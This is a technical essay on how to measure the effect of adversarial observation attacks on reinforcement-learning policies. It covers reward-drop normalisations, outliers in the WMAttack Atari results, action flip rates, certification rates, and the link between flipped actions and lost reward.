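The weakness of $I$ is that the evaluator has to supply the minimum return. Pong can't go below −21 and Freeway can't go below 0, but many tasks have no natural minimum. Half Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed, so the faster it runs backwards, the lower its return. An evaluator could use the lowest return seen so far. Oikarinen and colleagues' strongest attack on a standard PPO policy reduced its return there from 5,566 to 1,484. If 1,484 is the minimum, that attack has an $I$ of 1. If a later attack reduces the return to 0, the older attack's $I$ falls to 0.73, and every published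 figure for that task needs correcting. A theoretical lower bound would be stable, but it could be so far below the returns policies actually get that every attack would look weak.

Measuring a reward drop against a game's minimum score can understate an attack's effect if even random play scores well above that minimum. In Time Pilot, a change of perspective left Korkmaz's victim with 3,550 points and an $I$ of 0.624. Korkmaz's results for this game fit a clean score of about 9,440 and a minimum of 0. A random player scores 3,568, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, so the victim was playing no better than chance and $I_{\text{rand}}$ is 1.00. The lower value of $I$ could wrongly suggest that the policy kept more than a third of its ability.

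The same problem arises in Boxing, where the score is punches landed minus punches received and runs from −100 to 100, because a boxer who lands 100 wins outright. WMAttack's $D$ for this game is 0.973. If the victim's clean score was 82, the published DreamerV3 average for a small training budget, the attack brought it down to about 1. $I$ is then 0.44, because an even fight lies halfway between a knockout win and a knockout defeat. $I_{\text{rand}}$ is 0.98, because a random player also averages about 0 against the game's built-in opponent. Both values are correct, since the attack erased nearly all the skill the policy had learned but did less than half the damage a policy could suffer in that game.

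A random-policy baseline gives $I_{\text{rand}}$ the wrong sign when the trained policy scores below random play. In Skiing, the published scores are −29,965 for DreamerV3 and −29,926 for PPO, against −17,098 for random play. The divisor is therefore negative, and an attack that lowered the score further would have a negative $I_{\text{rand}}$. The measure is also unstable when the trained policy scores barely above random play. PPO's 73 points in Private Eye are only 48 above random play, in a game where a human scores 69,571. Losing 100 points there would give an $I_{\text{rand}}$ above 2. The DreamerV3 paper notes that the random and human reference scores vary across the literature, so anyone reporting a figure based on them has to state which set they used.

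All these divisors except $H$ contain the victim's own clean return, so it is risky to compare victims with them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested three Half Cheetah policies at a budget of 0.075, two of which had training meant to make them robust.

| Half Cheetah policy | Clean | Attacked | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (undefended) | 5,566.0 | 5,179.3 | 0.069 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724.3 | 4,480.0 | 0.052 |
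| SA-PPO | 4,175.0 | 4,178.5 | −0.001 |

Ranking the policies by $D$ reverses their ranking by attacked return. SA-PPO lost nothing under this attack, but the undefended policy still earned 1,000 points more, so an owner who expected this attack would do better with the undefended policy. At twice the budget, the undefended policy collapsed and the ranking by attacked return changed. Readers can see all of this in a table of clean and attacked returns, but not from $D$ values alone.

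### The WMAttack average

Guo and colleagues report a mean $D$ of 1.034 for WMAttack over 26 Atari games, compared with 0.497 for the Claudini-style baseline and 0.446 for random search. The per-game results show that WMAttack did not take every point from almost every victim, even though its mean is above the $D$ of about 1 that normally results from losing everything.

$D$ can exceed 1 only if the attacked return is below −1. If the clean return is zero or more, $D > 1$ means $J_0 - J_\delta > J_0 + 1$, so $J_\delta < -1$. If the clean return is negative, the attacked return must be even lower. $D$ exceeds 1 in only two of the 26 games, Pong (1.971) and Private Eye (7.146). Private Eye accounts for 27% of the total $D$ and more than half of the total utility.

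In the next table, only the first column of figures appears in the paper. The other three were recalculated from its per-game drops. The interquartile mean is the average drop across the middle half of the games.

| Mean $D$ on Atari | All 26 games | Without Private Eye | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Claudini-style | 0.497 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
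| Random search | 0.446 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The typical victim still lost a severe share of its clean return, about 80%. WMAttack leads under every summary statistic, and its median drop is more than twice that of the Claudini-style baseline. Guo and colleagues write that a small number of outliers does not drive the gains. That is true of which method is best, but it is less well supported for the size of the lead, since Private Eye accounts for a third of the difference between the two means.

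The ranking of the two baselines depends much more on Private Eye. The Claudini-style search beats random search by 0.05 on the mean of all 26 games, but by less than 0.01 when Private Eye is excluded. The medians and interquartile means still slightly favour the Claudini-style search, but the difference in means gives almost no evidence that its use of feedback helped.

The same caution applies when comparing the language models that propose WMAttack's configurations. Qwen2.5 reached a mean $D$ of 1.034 with 3 billion parameters and 0.916 with 7 billion. Guo and colleagues conclude that larger models are not uniformly better at proposing configurations. However, the gap of 0.118 is an average over 26 games, so a difference of about 3.1 on Private Eye alone would be enough to produce it. On that game, $D$ ranged from −3.286 for the best FAB configuration to 7.146 for the best APGD-CE configuration,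 so a difference of 3.1 between two searches would be unremarkable.

The point loss represented by a $D$ of 7.146 depends on the victim's clean return, and DreamerV3's published scores for Private Eye vary widely. *HarmonyDream* (2023), which tests a modified version of the agent, quotes 882 as the originally published score and obtained 1,036 when rerunning the original code. A later version of the DreamerV3 paper reports 3,238 for the same training budget of 400,000 game steps, and 26,432 after 200 million steps. Several other agents score about 100. The following attacked returns would produce the drops that Guo and colleagues report.

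| If the clean return was | Attacked return at $D = 7.146$ | Attacked return at $D = -3.286$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −622 | 432 |
| 1,036 | −6,374 | 4,444 |
| 3,238 | −19,908 | 13,881 |
| 26,432 | −162,458 | 113,291 |

The last row is hard to believe, because an attack would have had to raise the victim's score above the record of 101,800 listed in the DreamerV3 paper. The other rows are possible in principle, but they differ by a factor of more than 30. Publishing the clean return beside each $D$ would show which row applies.

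Changing the divisor would change which game produces outliers in the average, but would not remove them. If the victims had the published scores for 400,000 steps, Private Eye's human-normalised drop would be only 0.33, because human players score so highly in that game. Boxing would become the extreme case, at about 6.7, because an average human beats the built-in opponent by only 12 punches. Only $I$ keeps every game at or below 1, provided that the minimum used is the true minimum.

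Pong has the opposite problem from Private Eye. The best $D$ values from all four attack families and both baselines lie between 1.85 and 1.97. A victim with a clean return of 19.6 that loses every point has a $D$ of 1.97, so every method most likely came close to the worst possible score. If so, Pong results can hardly distinguish strong attacks, even though Pong counts about twice as much as an ordinary game in the mean.

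Outliers also distort comparisons between sets of tasks. WMAttack's median $D$ is 0.81 on both Atari and the 20 control tasks, but its mean is 1.034 on Atari and 0.682 on the control tasks, which makes the Atari victims look about 50% more fragile. The control mean is lower because the victims lost almost no reward on three tasks, and no control task can have a drop far above 1 to offset them.

Comparisons between victims should use the same games for the same reason. The paper's mean for DreamerV2, an older version of the agent, is 0.539, about half the DreamerV3 figure, but it covers ten games instead of 26. On five games for which Guo and colleagues list preliminary DreamerV2 results (Alien, Amidar, Assault, Asterix and Bank Heist), the means are 0.44 for DreamerV2 and 0.77 for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 still lost more, but the ratio between the means falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

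### Victims with nothing to lose

In the WMAttack study, $D$ is 0.000 under every attack in Freeway and in pendulum swingup, a task in which the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright. The selected attacks still changed the victim's action at 52% of decision points in Freeway and 46% in pendulum swingup. The simplest explanation is a floor effect, in which the policy earns zero without an attack and zero is the lowest possible score, so no attack can lower its return.

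The published scores for Freeway support this. DreamerV3 averages 0 after 400,000 steps, and the rerun in *HarmonyDream* also scored 0. After 200 million steps, DreamerV3 scores 34. The WMAttack study uses the same 26 games as the standard benchmark for the 400,000-step budget, so its Freeway victim may well never have learned to cross the road.

Pendulum swingup is harder to explain, because DreamerV3's published score from images is 744. With a clean return of 744, $D$ rounds to 0.000 only if the attacked return is within 0.4 points of it. Five different kinds of attack are very unlikely to all change the return so little, especially when one of them changes nearly half the actions. The victim in this study more likely failed to learn the task, as did the PPO agent that earned 1 point in the same table of published scores.

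A zero of this kind counts in the average as a failed attack. The effect on WMAttack's averages is small. Leaving out Freeway raises its Atari mean from 1.034 to 1.075, and leaving out pendulum swingup raises its control mean from 0.682 to 0.718. But if a third of the victims in a benchmark had learned nothing, the mean drop would be a third lower for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the policies would look robust.

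With $I$, a victim already at the minimum gives 0 divided by 0, so the evaluator has to notice the problem. With $D$, the added 1 makes the result zero, which looks like an ordinary result. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving A3C out of their Freeway results because it had not learned the game. That seems the right approach, as long as the evaluator names the excluded games and fixes the rule beforehand, for example by requiring a clean return clearly above that of random play. Excluding games after seeing the attack results would let an evaluator drop the ones where the attack did badly.

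Some victims are in between, because random play earns a good part of their clean score. If the victims in the WMAttack study had the published scores for the small training budget, reducing them to random play would give a $D$ of 0.74 for the Demon Attack policy and 0.99 for the Kung Fu Master policy. WMAttack reached 0.740 on Demon Attack and 0.903 on Kung Fu Master, so it did better on Kung Fu Master by $D$. Measured against random play, however, it removed everything the Demon Attack policy had learned, while the Kung Fu Master policy kept about 9% of its advantage over random play.

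### Summaries for many games

Agarwal and colleagues studied how to summarise scores over many games, but to compare training algorithms rather than attacks. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the same 26 Atari games, then checked how much the conclusions would have changed with only a few training runs, as in most papers. A few outlying games dominated the mean, and the median was so noisy that a reliable comparison needed roughly 50 to 100 runs per game. They also found that dividing scores by those of a baseline agent, PPO, produced heavy tails on another benchmark, and recommended rescaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. This favours $I$ over $D$, because $D$ also divides by one agent's score, the victim's.

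Their preferred average is the interquartile mean, which pools the results, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Private Eye can't dominate it because the top quarter is discarded. Unlike the median, it still responds to failures. If WMAttack had caused no reward drop on the 12 games where its drop was smallest, the interquartile mean would fall from 0.80 to 0.49, while the median would stay at 0.81 because it depends only on the two games in the middle.

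For attacks, the discarded quarters may be the most interesting part, because someone deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy may care most about the tasks where it collapses. A performance profile includes these tasks by showing, for every threshold, the share of results above it. Agarwal and colleagues draw it as a curve over all runs, but a few points calculated from the per-game averages in the WMAttack study are enough to show the idea.

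| Games (of 26) with $D$ above | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMAttack | 25 | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| Claudini-style | 16 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Random search | 16 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Private Eye counts as one game in each column, however extreme its drop. WMAttack's count is never below either baseline's at any threshold, shown here or not. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, which Agarwal and colleagues note is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. It is better evidence for WMAttack than the mean of 1.034. Neither baseline dominates the other, because the Claudini-style search has more games above 0.50 and random search has more above 0.75. The profile still has the faults of the measure it is based on. For example, a Pong victim passes a threshold of 0.90 when it has lost less than half of the points it could lose.

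A summary also needs a margin of error, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing with the stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program randomly draws as many results as that game had, with repeats allowed, then computes the summary across all games from the redrawn results. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the summaries gives the interval. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

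In Agarwal and colleagues' study, each run trained a new policy. An attack evaluation usually keeps one victim per game and repeats only the episodes, so the interval covers randomness in the episodes but not differences between policies trained with the same algorithm. The method also keeps the list of games fixed, so it could put a narrow interval around 1.034 even though removing a single game lowers the figure to 0.79. An evaluator should therefore also check how much the summary changes when each game is left out in turn. The method also needs the result of every episode. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs for this reason, and an attack benchmark could release all its episode results.

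The simplest summary is a count of wins. WMAttack has the largest drop in 24 of the 26 Atari games. It loses narrowly to both baselines in Breakout and ties in Freeway, where every method scored zero. It also wins 18 of the 20 control tasks. A win count has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the choice of divisor, because the order of attacks within a game is the same under $D$, $I$, $I_{\text{rand}}$ and $H$. For example, WMAttack hurt the Private Eye victim most, whatever minimum score is used for that game.

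Counting wins ignores the size of each win. WMAttack gets one win for Hero, where its drop was 0.643 and the better baseline's was 0.096. It also gets one win for Pong, where the drops were 1.971 and 1.942, a difference of about half a point per game if the victim was a strong player. Agarwal and colleagues' refined version, the probability of improvement, estimates how likely one method is to beat the other in a single run on a randomly chosen game. It accounts for luck, but it too gives the same result whether a method is better by 1% in every game or by 100%.

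Win counts are still useful for checking whether a method's lead depends on one extreme game. The Claudini-style search causes a larger reward drop than random search in 15 games, a smaller one in 10 and the same in one. Two equally good methods would often produce a split this uneven by chance.

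## Counting changed actions

The action flip rate, $F$, is the share of decision points at which the attack changes the action the policy selects. It runs from 0 to 1 in every game, so it needs no divisor. It does not measure damage. For example, in Freeway, the attack selected in the WMAttack study changed about half of the victim's actions without lowering its return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even an attack built to change the action as much as possible isn't aimed at causing harm.

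### Two observations of one state

Suppose the policy has a fixed list of actions, such as joystick moves. The evaluator compares its top action on the clean observation $o_t$ with its top action on the perturbed observation $\tilde o_t$. Over $N$ episodes, with $T_i$ decision points in episode $i$,

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid o_{i,t}) \neq \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid \tilde o_{i,t})\right].$$

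The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. For a DQN, Q-values replace the probabilities.

The clean and perturbed observations must show the same true state, so the evaluator plays one attacked episode and queries the policy twice at each step. The evaluator records the policy's top action on the clean observation without executing it, and executes the action the policy selects on the perturbed observation. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses the same comparison to define a successful attack at a single state.

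Comparing a clean episode and an attacked episode step by step gives the wrong number of flips. Suppose the attacker perturbs only step 100 of a 1,000-step game of Pong and flips that one action. From step 101 on, the policy faces different situations in the two games. If its actions differ on two thirds of the remaining 900 steps, the comparison gives 601 flips instead of one, and a flip rate of 60% instead of 0.1%. Two clean games with different random events would also seem to contain hundreds of flips.

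The flip rate also needs a rule for averaging across episodes. Suppose an attack flips 90 of 100 actions in a short episode and 100 of 1,000 in a long one. Pooling the steps, as the formula does, gives 17%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 50%. Guo and colleagues average "over rollout steps and episodes", which could describe either method.

An evaluator can also execute the clean action at every step and count how often the perturbed observation would have changed that action. This measures flips in the states the policy normally visits, while the usual procedure measures them in the states the attack leads to. The policy may have weaker preferences in those states, which are easier to overturn, so the two flip rates can differ for the same attack and victim.

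### Victims with memory

Because DreamerV3's internal state carries information from earlier steps, the evaluator has to decide which history to use for the clean comparison. The evaluator can keep the memory that the attack has already affected and replace only the current observation with a clean one, which isolates the effect of the current perturbation. Alternatively, the evaluator can run a separate copy of the victim on clean observations of the same true states, give it the actions the attacked victim took, and compare the two copies' choices. This also includes the accumulated effect of earlier perturbations.

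Suppose the attacker perturbs the first ten observations and then stops. At step 11, the shared-memory comparison gives the policy the same memory and the same clean image twice, so it can't detect a flip. The separate copy may still choose a different action from the victim, whose memory was affected by the ten perturbed images.

The WMAttack paper defines $F$ by comparing the top actions for two internal states, $z_t$ and $\tilde z_t$, but it is unclear which comparison Guo and colleagues made. Elsewhere in the paper, $z_t$ belongs to an agent that has received only clean observations and taken its own clean actions, which would mean $F$ compares two separate episodes. But they also describe $F$ in words as how often the perturbed observation changes the selected action, which suggests a comparison at the same state. Both the shared-memory and the separate-copy versions fit that description.

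A simple check is to run the whole procedure with a budget of zero. Any flips must then come from the procedure itself, for example from the random numbers DreamerV3 draws when it forms its internal state.

### Policies that choose at random

If a stochastic policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions, two independent draws match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. An evaluator who compared sampled actions would therefore record a flip rate of 0.62 for an attack that did nothing. Comparing the most probable actions, as in the formula for $F$, avoids this.

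However, comparing only the top actions can miss most of the change in the probabilities. Suppose an attack moves a policy from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). The top action is the same, so this isn't a flip, though the policy now picks its second action nearly half the time. A move from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) is a flip, though the policy behaves almost exactly as before.

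The total variation distance compares the whole distributions. For clean probabilities $p$ and attacked probabilities $q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. In the two examples it is 0.40 and 0.01, which matches the size of the change much better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that for a DQN, which always takes its top action, the distance is 0 when the top action stays the same and 1 when it changes. Its average over decision points then equals $F$.

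Attackers can use such a distance as a target. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that many attacks work badly on stochastic policies because they draw one action from the policy and try to move the output away from it. A nearby action may serve the victim just as well. Their attack, DAPGD, tries to move the whole distribution by maximising the Bhattacharyya distance,

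$$B(p,q) = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}\,da .$$

The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. When they are identical, it equals 1 and the distance is 0. As the overlap shrinks towards 0, the distance grows without limit. DAPGD adds a little random noise to the observation, then takes 50 or 100 small steps in the direction that increases the distance, staying within the budget.

Duan and colleagues tested the attack on simulated race cars that had to reach a goal, circle a track or press buttons, and averaged rewards over 1,000 episodes in three experiments. They report a reward drop 22.03% higher than the best of seven baseline attacks achieved. This is the average of 18.67% for ordinary policies and 25.38% for policies trained to resist an older attack. The gains per task, recalculated from the published rewards, vary a lot.

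| DAPGD's extra reward drop over the best baseline | Goal | Circle | Button | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policies | 6.5% | 4.8% | 44.7% | 18.67% |
| Defended policies | 49.1% | 5.6% | 21.4% | 25.38% |

The percentages compare one drop with another, so they look larger than the change in the cars' performance. Ordinary policies lost an average of 28.5% of their clean return under DAPGD and 23.4% under the best baseline for each task. On the Button task, Duan and colleagues also tried three other distances between distributions in the same attack, and the Bhattacharyya distance lowered the reward most. This is decent evidence that it is a good objective for an attacker to maximize, but weaker evidence that it is useful as a reported measure, because the comparisons are all in reward.

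### Continuous actions and the threshold κ

A robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, such as one command per motor. Almost any perturbation changes these numbers slightly, so counting every difference as a flip would put $F$ near 1 for every attack. Guo and colleagues add up the absolute changes and count a flip only when the total exceeds a threshold:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_{t,j} - \tilde a_{t,j}| > \kappa ,$$

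where $d$ is the number of commands. Their definition calls $\kappa$ "a small threshold" without giving a value.

With a fixed threshold $\kappa$, an action is more likely to count as flipped on a robot with more motors. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1, commands run from −1 to 1, and an attack shifts every command by 0.02. The total change is 0.02 for a robot with one motor and 0.24 for a robot with twelve, so only the second counts as a flip, even though the shift per motor is the same.

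The WMAttack results fit this explanation. Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a single motor, has the lowest flip rate of the 20 control tasks, at 0.328. The quadruped has twelve motor commands, and its flip rates are 0.994 for running and 1.000 for walking. Grouping all the tasks by number of commands shows the same pattern. The last column covers only the 14 tasks for which FAB was the selected attack, because FAB tends to produce high flip rates.

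| Commands | Tasks | Mean $F$ | Mean $F$, FAB only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acrobot, cartpole (4), pendulum | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Ball in cup, finger (3), reacher (2) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 4 | Hopper (2) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 6 | Cheetah, walker (3) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 12 | Quadruped (2) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The flip rate rises with each increase in the number of commands, but this is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in their bodies, their victims and how sensitive each policy is to its input. Only two tasks have twelve commands. Recomputing $F$ with a threshold that grows with the number of commands would show how much of the pattern comes from $\kappa$.

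Random sampling could add to the effect. In the paper's notation for the attack, the two actions are random draws from the policy. If the evaluator compared such draws instead of the policy's average commands, some flips would occur even without an attack. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per command and $\kappa = 0.1$, two draws from the same distribution would count as a flip 48% of the time for one motor and almost always for twelve.

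*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the mean change per command instead of the sum, and counts an attack as successful when the mean exceeds 0.1. A shift of 0.02 in every command therefore gives the same result for any number of motors. However, the mean can be small even when one command changes a lot. If an attack sends one of twelve motors from rest to full power and leaves the others alone, the mean change is 0.083, which doesn't count as a success. The threshold can also be too low to distinguish attacks well. On an undefended walking robot, every attack tested succeeded at least 96% of the time.

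Total variation distance needs some adjustment here as well. If a policy always outputs one exact command, any change at all leaves two distributions with no overlap, and the distance is 1. Zhang and colleagues get around this by imagining that the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each command. For two actions a distance $d$ apart (now the straight-line distance), the total variation distance is

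$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \approx \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \quad \text{for small } d,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their printed approximation is twice as large, which corresponds to leaving out the factor of ½ in the definition. The measure rises smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold, but someone still has to choose $\sigma$. When $d$ is 0.1, the distance is 0.38 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.04 for $\sigma = 1$.

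Any single cut-off discards information the evaluator already has. A curve showing, for each possible $\kappa$, the share of decision points at which the change exceeds $\kappa$ would let readers choose their own cut-off.

### Flips between actions with the same effect

Some flips change the name of the action without affecting the game. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the Atari game *Pong* lists six actions: NOOP (do nothing), FIRE, RIGHT, LEFT, RIGHTFIRE and LEFTFIRE. They form three pairs that differ only in whether the player presses the fire button. If the button does nothing during a rally, a flip from RIGHT to RIGHTFIRE raises $F$ but doesn't change the game.

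The Pong page doesn't describe what the button does. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, most games' default lists leave out actions that have no effect, which is some reason to think the button has an effect at some point in the game. An evaluator can check this by saving the emulator's state, trying both actions from it, and comparing the states that follow. The result may vary within a game, since an action such as moving right does nothing when the paddle is already at the edge of the screen.

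If flips landed at random on the other five actions, a fifth of them would land on the paired action, which has the same effect. The real share could be much higher, because a well-trained policy gives paired actions nearly the same Q-value, so a tiny perturbation can switch it from one to the other. These flips would make the policy look fragile even though they don't change the outcome.

The evaluator can fix this by grouping equivalent actions before comparing them. For a stochastic policy, the evaluator adds up the probabilities in each group. If a policy gives LEFT 0.4, RIGHT 0.3 and RIGHTFIRE 0.3, its most likely single action is LEFT, but it moves right 60% of the time. For a DQN, the evaluator checks which group contains the highest Q-value.

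Even a flip between actions with different effects may not affect the game immediately. In the current version of Pong, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. $F$ counts the actions the policy selects, which aren't always the ones the game executes.

### Attack success rate and the share of steps attacked

Many papers report an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For an untargeted attack on a policy, a success usually means a changed action. The difference from $F$ is in the denominator, because $F$ divides by all decision points, including those the attacker left alone. If the victim has no memory,

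$$F = \text{share of steps attacked} \times \text{attack success rate}.$$

An attacker who perturbs a quarter of the steps and succeeds at 90% of those has a success rate of 0.90 and a flip rate of 0.225 (0.25 × 0.90). Ali and colleagues attack every step, so the two rates should be equal for their Atari victims. If the victim has memory, actions can also change at steps the attacker skipped, and the flip rate no longer equals this product.

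The share of steps attacked is more informative than the number. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which covers attacks on self-driving policies, lists the average number of attacks beside the collision rate. If a crash ends the episode, causing one early leaves fewer steps to attack, so a low count could mean either that the attacker was selective or that the drive was short.

Success rates for targeted attacks need to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Ali and colleagues chose the target action at random at each step, and Pong has six actions, so a victim unaffected by the attack would match the target about 17% of the time. Several of their targeted attacks on Pong had success rates of 16% or 17%, and the victims still won by about 20 points, so those attacks most likely had no effect.

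Outside control, an attack often counts as successful when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer separate decision questions, leaves out questions the model already gets wrong. It runs each remaining question three times and counts a success only if at least two of the attacked answers are wrong. This guards against random errors, since a model that errs by chance on a tenth of its calls would give two or more wrong answers out of three only 2.8% of the time. Tests of control policies could also repeat each decision, but they couldn't exclude decisions the policy already gets wrong, because nobody has a list of correct actions.

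In robotics, "attack success rate" can refer to a whole task. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots that follow instructions, reports an attack success rate, two measures of how the actions changed, and the change in how often the robot completes its task.

### What a certificate adds

$F$ describes one attack, and a better attack could flip many more actions. The action certification rate is instead the share of decision points at which a proof guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

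For each action, the proof calculates lower and upper limits on the Q-value that hold for all the allowed observations. If the top action's lower limit is above every other action's upper limit, no allowed attack can change the choice of action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) simplifies the calculation by using a network whose outputs can't change by more than the largest change in any input. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can then lower the top action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise another's by at most $\epsilon$, so a lead of more than $2\epsilon$ guarantees that the action stays the same.

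For each state, *CROP* (2021) computes the largest attack budget at which the policy's action is guaranteed not to change. The certification rate at any budget is the share of states whose guaranteed budget is at least that large, so one set of calculations gives the rate at every budget.

Between the flips an attack finds and the flips a proof rules out lies the true worst case, $F_{\max}$, the share of states in which at least one allowed perturbation changes the action. On the same set of states,

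$$F \leq F_{\max} \leq 1 - \text{action certification rate}.$$

For small problems, Gross and colleagues can list every action the policy could take after an allowed change to one feature of the observation. A state counts towards $F_{\max}$ if its list has more than one action. This is not feasible for image input because there are too many possible changes. A typical DQN's input has 28,224 brightness values, and with a budget of 1/255 each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, giving up to $3^{28{,}224}$ images to check.

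Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN, called SA-DQN, to keep its top action under perturbation, and reported its certification rates at a budget of 1/255. Training for the version in this table used the kind of bounds that the proof needs.

| SA-DQN trained with bounds | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action certification rate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |
| Upper limit on flips | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 52.5% |
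| Clean return | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235.4 | 44,638 |
| Return under a ten-step attack | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232.4 | 44,732 |

In Road Runner, the proof doesn't rule out an attacker flipping more than half of the actions, but the attack didn't lower the return. The attack may have flipped few actions, or the flips may have been harmless. Reporting $F$ beside the certification rate would help distinguish these cases.

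A low certification rate isn't evidence that a policy is fragile, because the proof may be too weak. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of SA-DQN without the bounds, against perturbations found by search. Its certification rate was zero in all four games, but the effect of attacks varied. Under attack, it still won every point in Pong, while its return in Freeway fell from 33.9 to 23.7.

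The upper limit also applies only to the states the evaluator checked, which in the 2023 paper came from unattacked episodes. If the proof covers every state the victim meets, the attack can't change any action, so the game goes on as it would have without the attack and the return stays the same. At a rate of 0.984, about 16 decisions in every 1,000 have no guarantee. A flip at any of them could take the victim into states the evaluator never checked, where the limit of 1.6% no longer holds.

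## How changed actions turn into lost reward

For a policy with one fixed action per observation, the reward drop exactly equals the number of steps in the episode, times the flip rate, times the average future reward lost per changed action. Two attacks with the same flip rate can therefore reduce reward by very different amounts, because they may change actions at different steps or replace them with different alternatives.

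### From flips to reward

The equation follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 as a way to compare two policies. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restates the lemma for attacks. The version needed here has a short proof.

Suppose every episode lasts $T$ steps. Let $H_k$ be the victim's expected return if the attack runs for the first $k$ steps and then stops. $H_0$ is the clean return, $H_T$ is the attacked return, and the reward drop is a sum of small differences:

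$$J_0 - J_\delta = (H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{T-1} - H_T).$$

The episodes behind $H_{k-1}$ and $H_k$ are alike until step $k$. At that step the victim takes its clean action $a_k$ in one and the action $\tilde a_k$ that the attack produces in the other. In both, it follows the clean policy from then on. The difference between them is therefore the expected value of

$$c_k = Q(s_k, a_k) - Q(s_k, \tilde a_k),$$

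where $Q$ is the undiscounted reward over the remaining steps. This is the cost of a flip. It is zero whenever the attack leaves the action unchanged, so only the flips contribute to the sum. There are $T \times F$ of them on average, and if $\bar c$ is their average cost,

$$J_0 - J_\delta = T \times F \times \bar c .$$

If episodes vary in length, the equation still holds with $T$ as the average length of the attacked episodes, as long as $F$ is computed over the steps of all episodes together. For a stochastic policy, the loss at each step is the difference between the average Q-values under the clean and attacked action probabilities.

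The average $\bar c$ covers the states that the victim reaches under attack, which can differ a lot from the states in clean episodes. Suppose a robot has two chances to turn towards its goal and needs only one. In a clean episode it takes the first turn and never reaches the second. If an attack flips only the first decision, the robot loses no reward because the clean policy then takes the second turn, but if the attack flips both, the robot loses the whole reward. An evaluator who measured the reward lost from each flip only in clean episodes would get zero everywhere and conclude that the robot was safe.

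A flip can also increase the reward, if the victim's own choice was worse than the one the attack produced. In Freeway, the attack selected in the WMAttack study changed half the actions without lowering the return, so the average reward lost per flip was zero.

If the evaluator counts only action flips, the equation is approximate for victims with memory, such as DreamerV3, because a perturbation that leaves the current action unchanged can still reduce reward later.

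Dividing the reward drop by the number of flips gives $\bar c$, the average reward lost per flip. To find the loss from one particular flip, an evaluator can save the simulator's state, play on from it many times with each of the two actions, and compare the average returns. Subtracting the victim's own Q-values for the two actions is much faster, but those values are only estimates, and some training methods distort them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values in an episode of Freeway. They attribute the bias to its training, which enforces a gap of 1 between actions even when the true difference is smaller. Losses calculated from such a network's Q-values would be too high.

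### When 2% of flips do more damage than 60%

In a simple example, a delivery robot's episodes last 100 steps. At two of the steps it chooses a door, and each correct door earns 20 points. At the other 98 it chooses between a smooth track and a rough one, and taking the rough track subtracts 0.05 points for wear. No choice affects any later one. The clean policy always chooses correctly and earns 40 points.

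| | Flip rate | Average cost of a flip | Reward drop | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on 60 track choices | 60% | 0.05 | 100 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 | 37 |
| Attack on both door choices | 2% | 20 | 100 × 0.02 × 20 = 40 | 0 |

The second attack changes one thirtieth as many actions as the first, so it reduces total reward more whenever its average flip loses more than 30 times as much reward. Here the average flip loses 400 times as much. Gaps this large are plausible in games with rare rewards, where most decisions barely matter.

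### How far errors can compound

The equation also gives a worst case. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, one flip can reduce the total reward by at most the points still available, which never exceed $T$. The reward drop is therefore at most $T \times F \times T = T^2F$.

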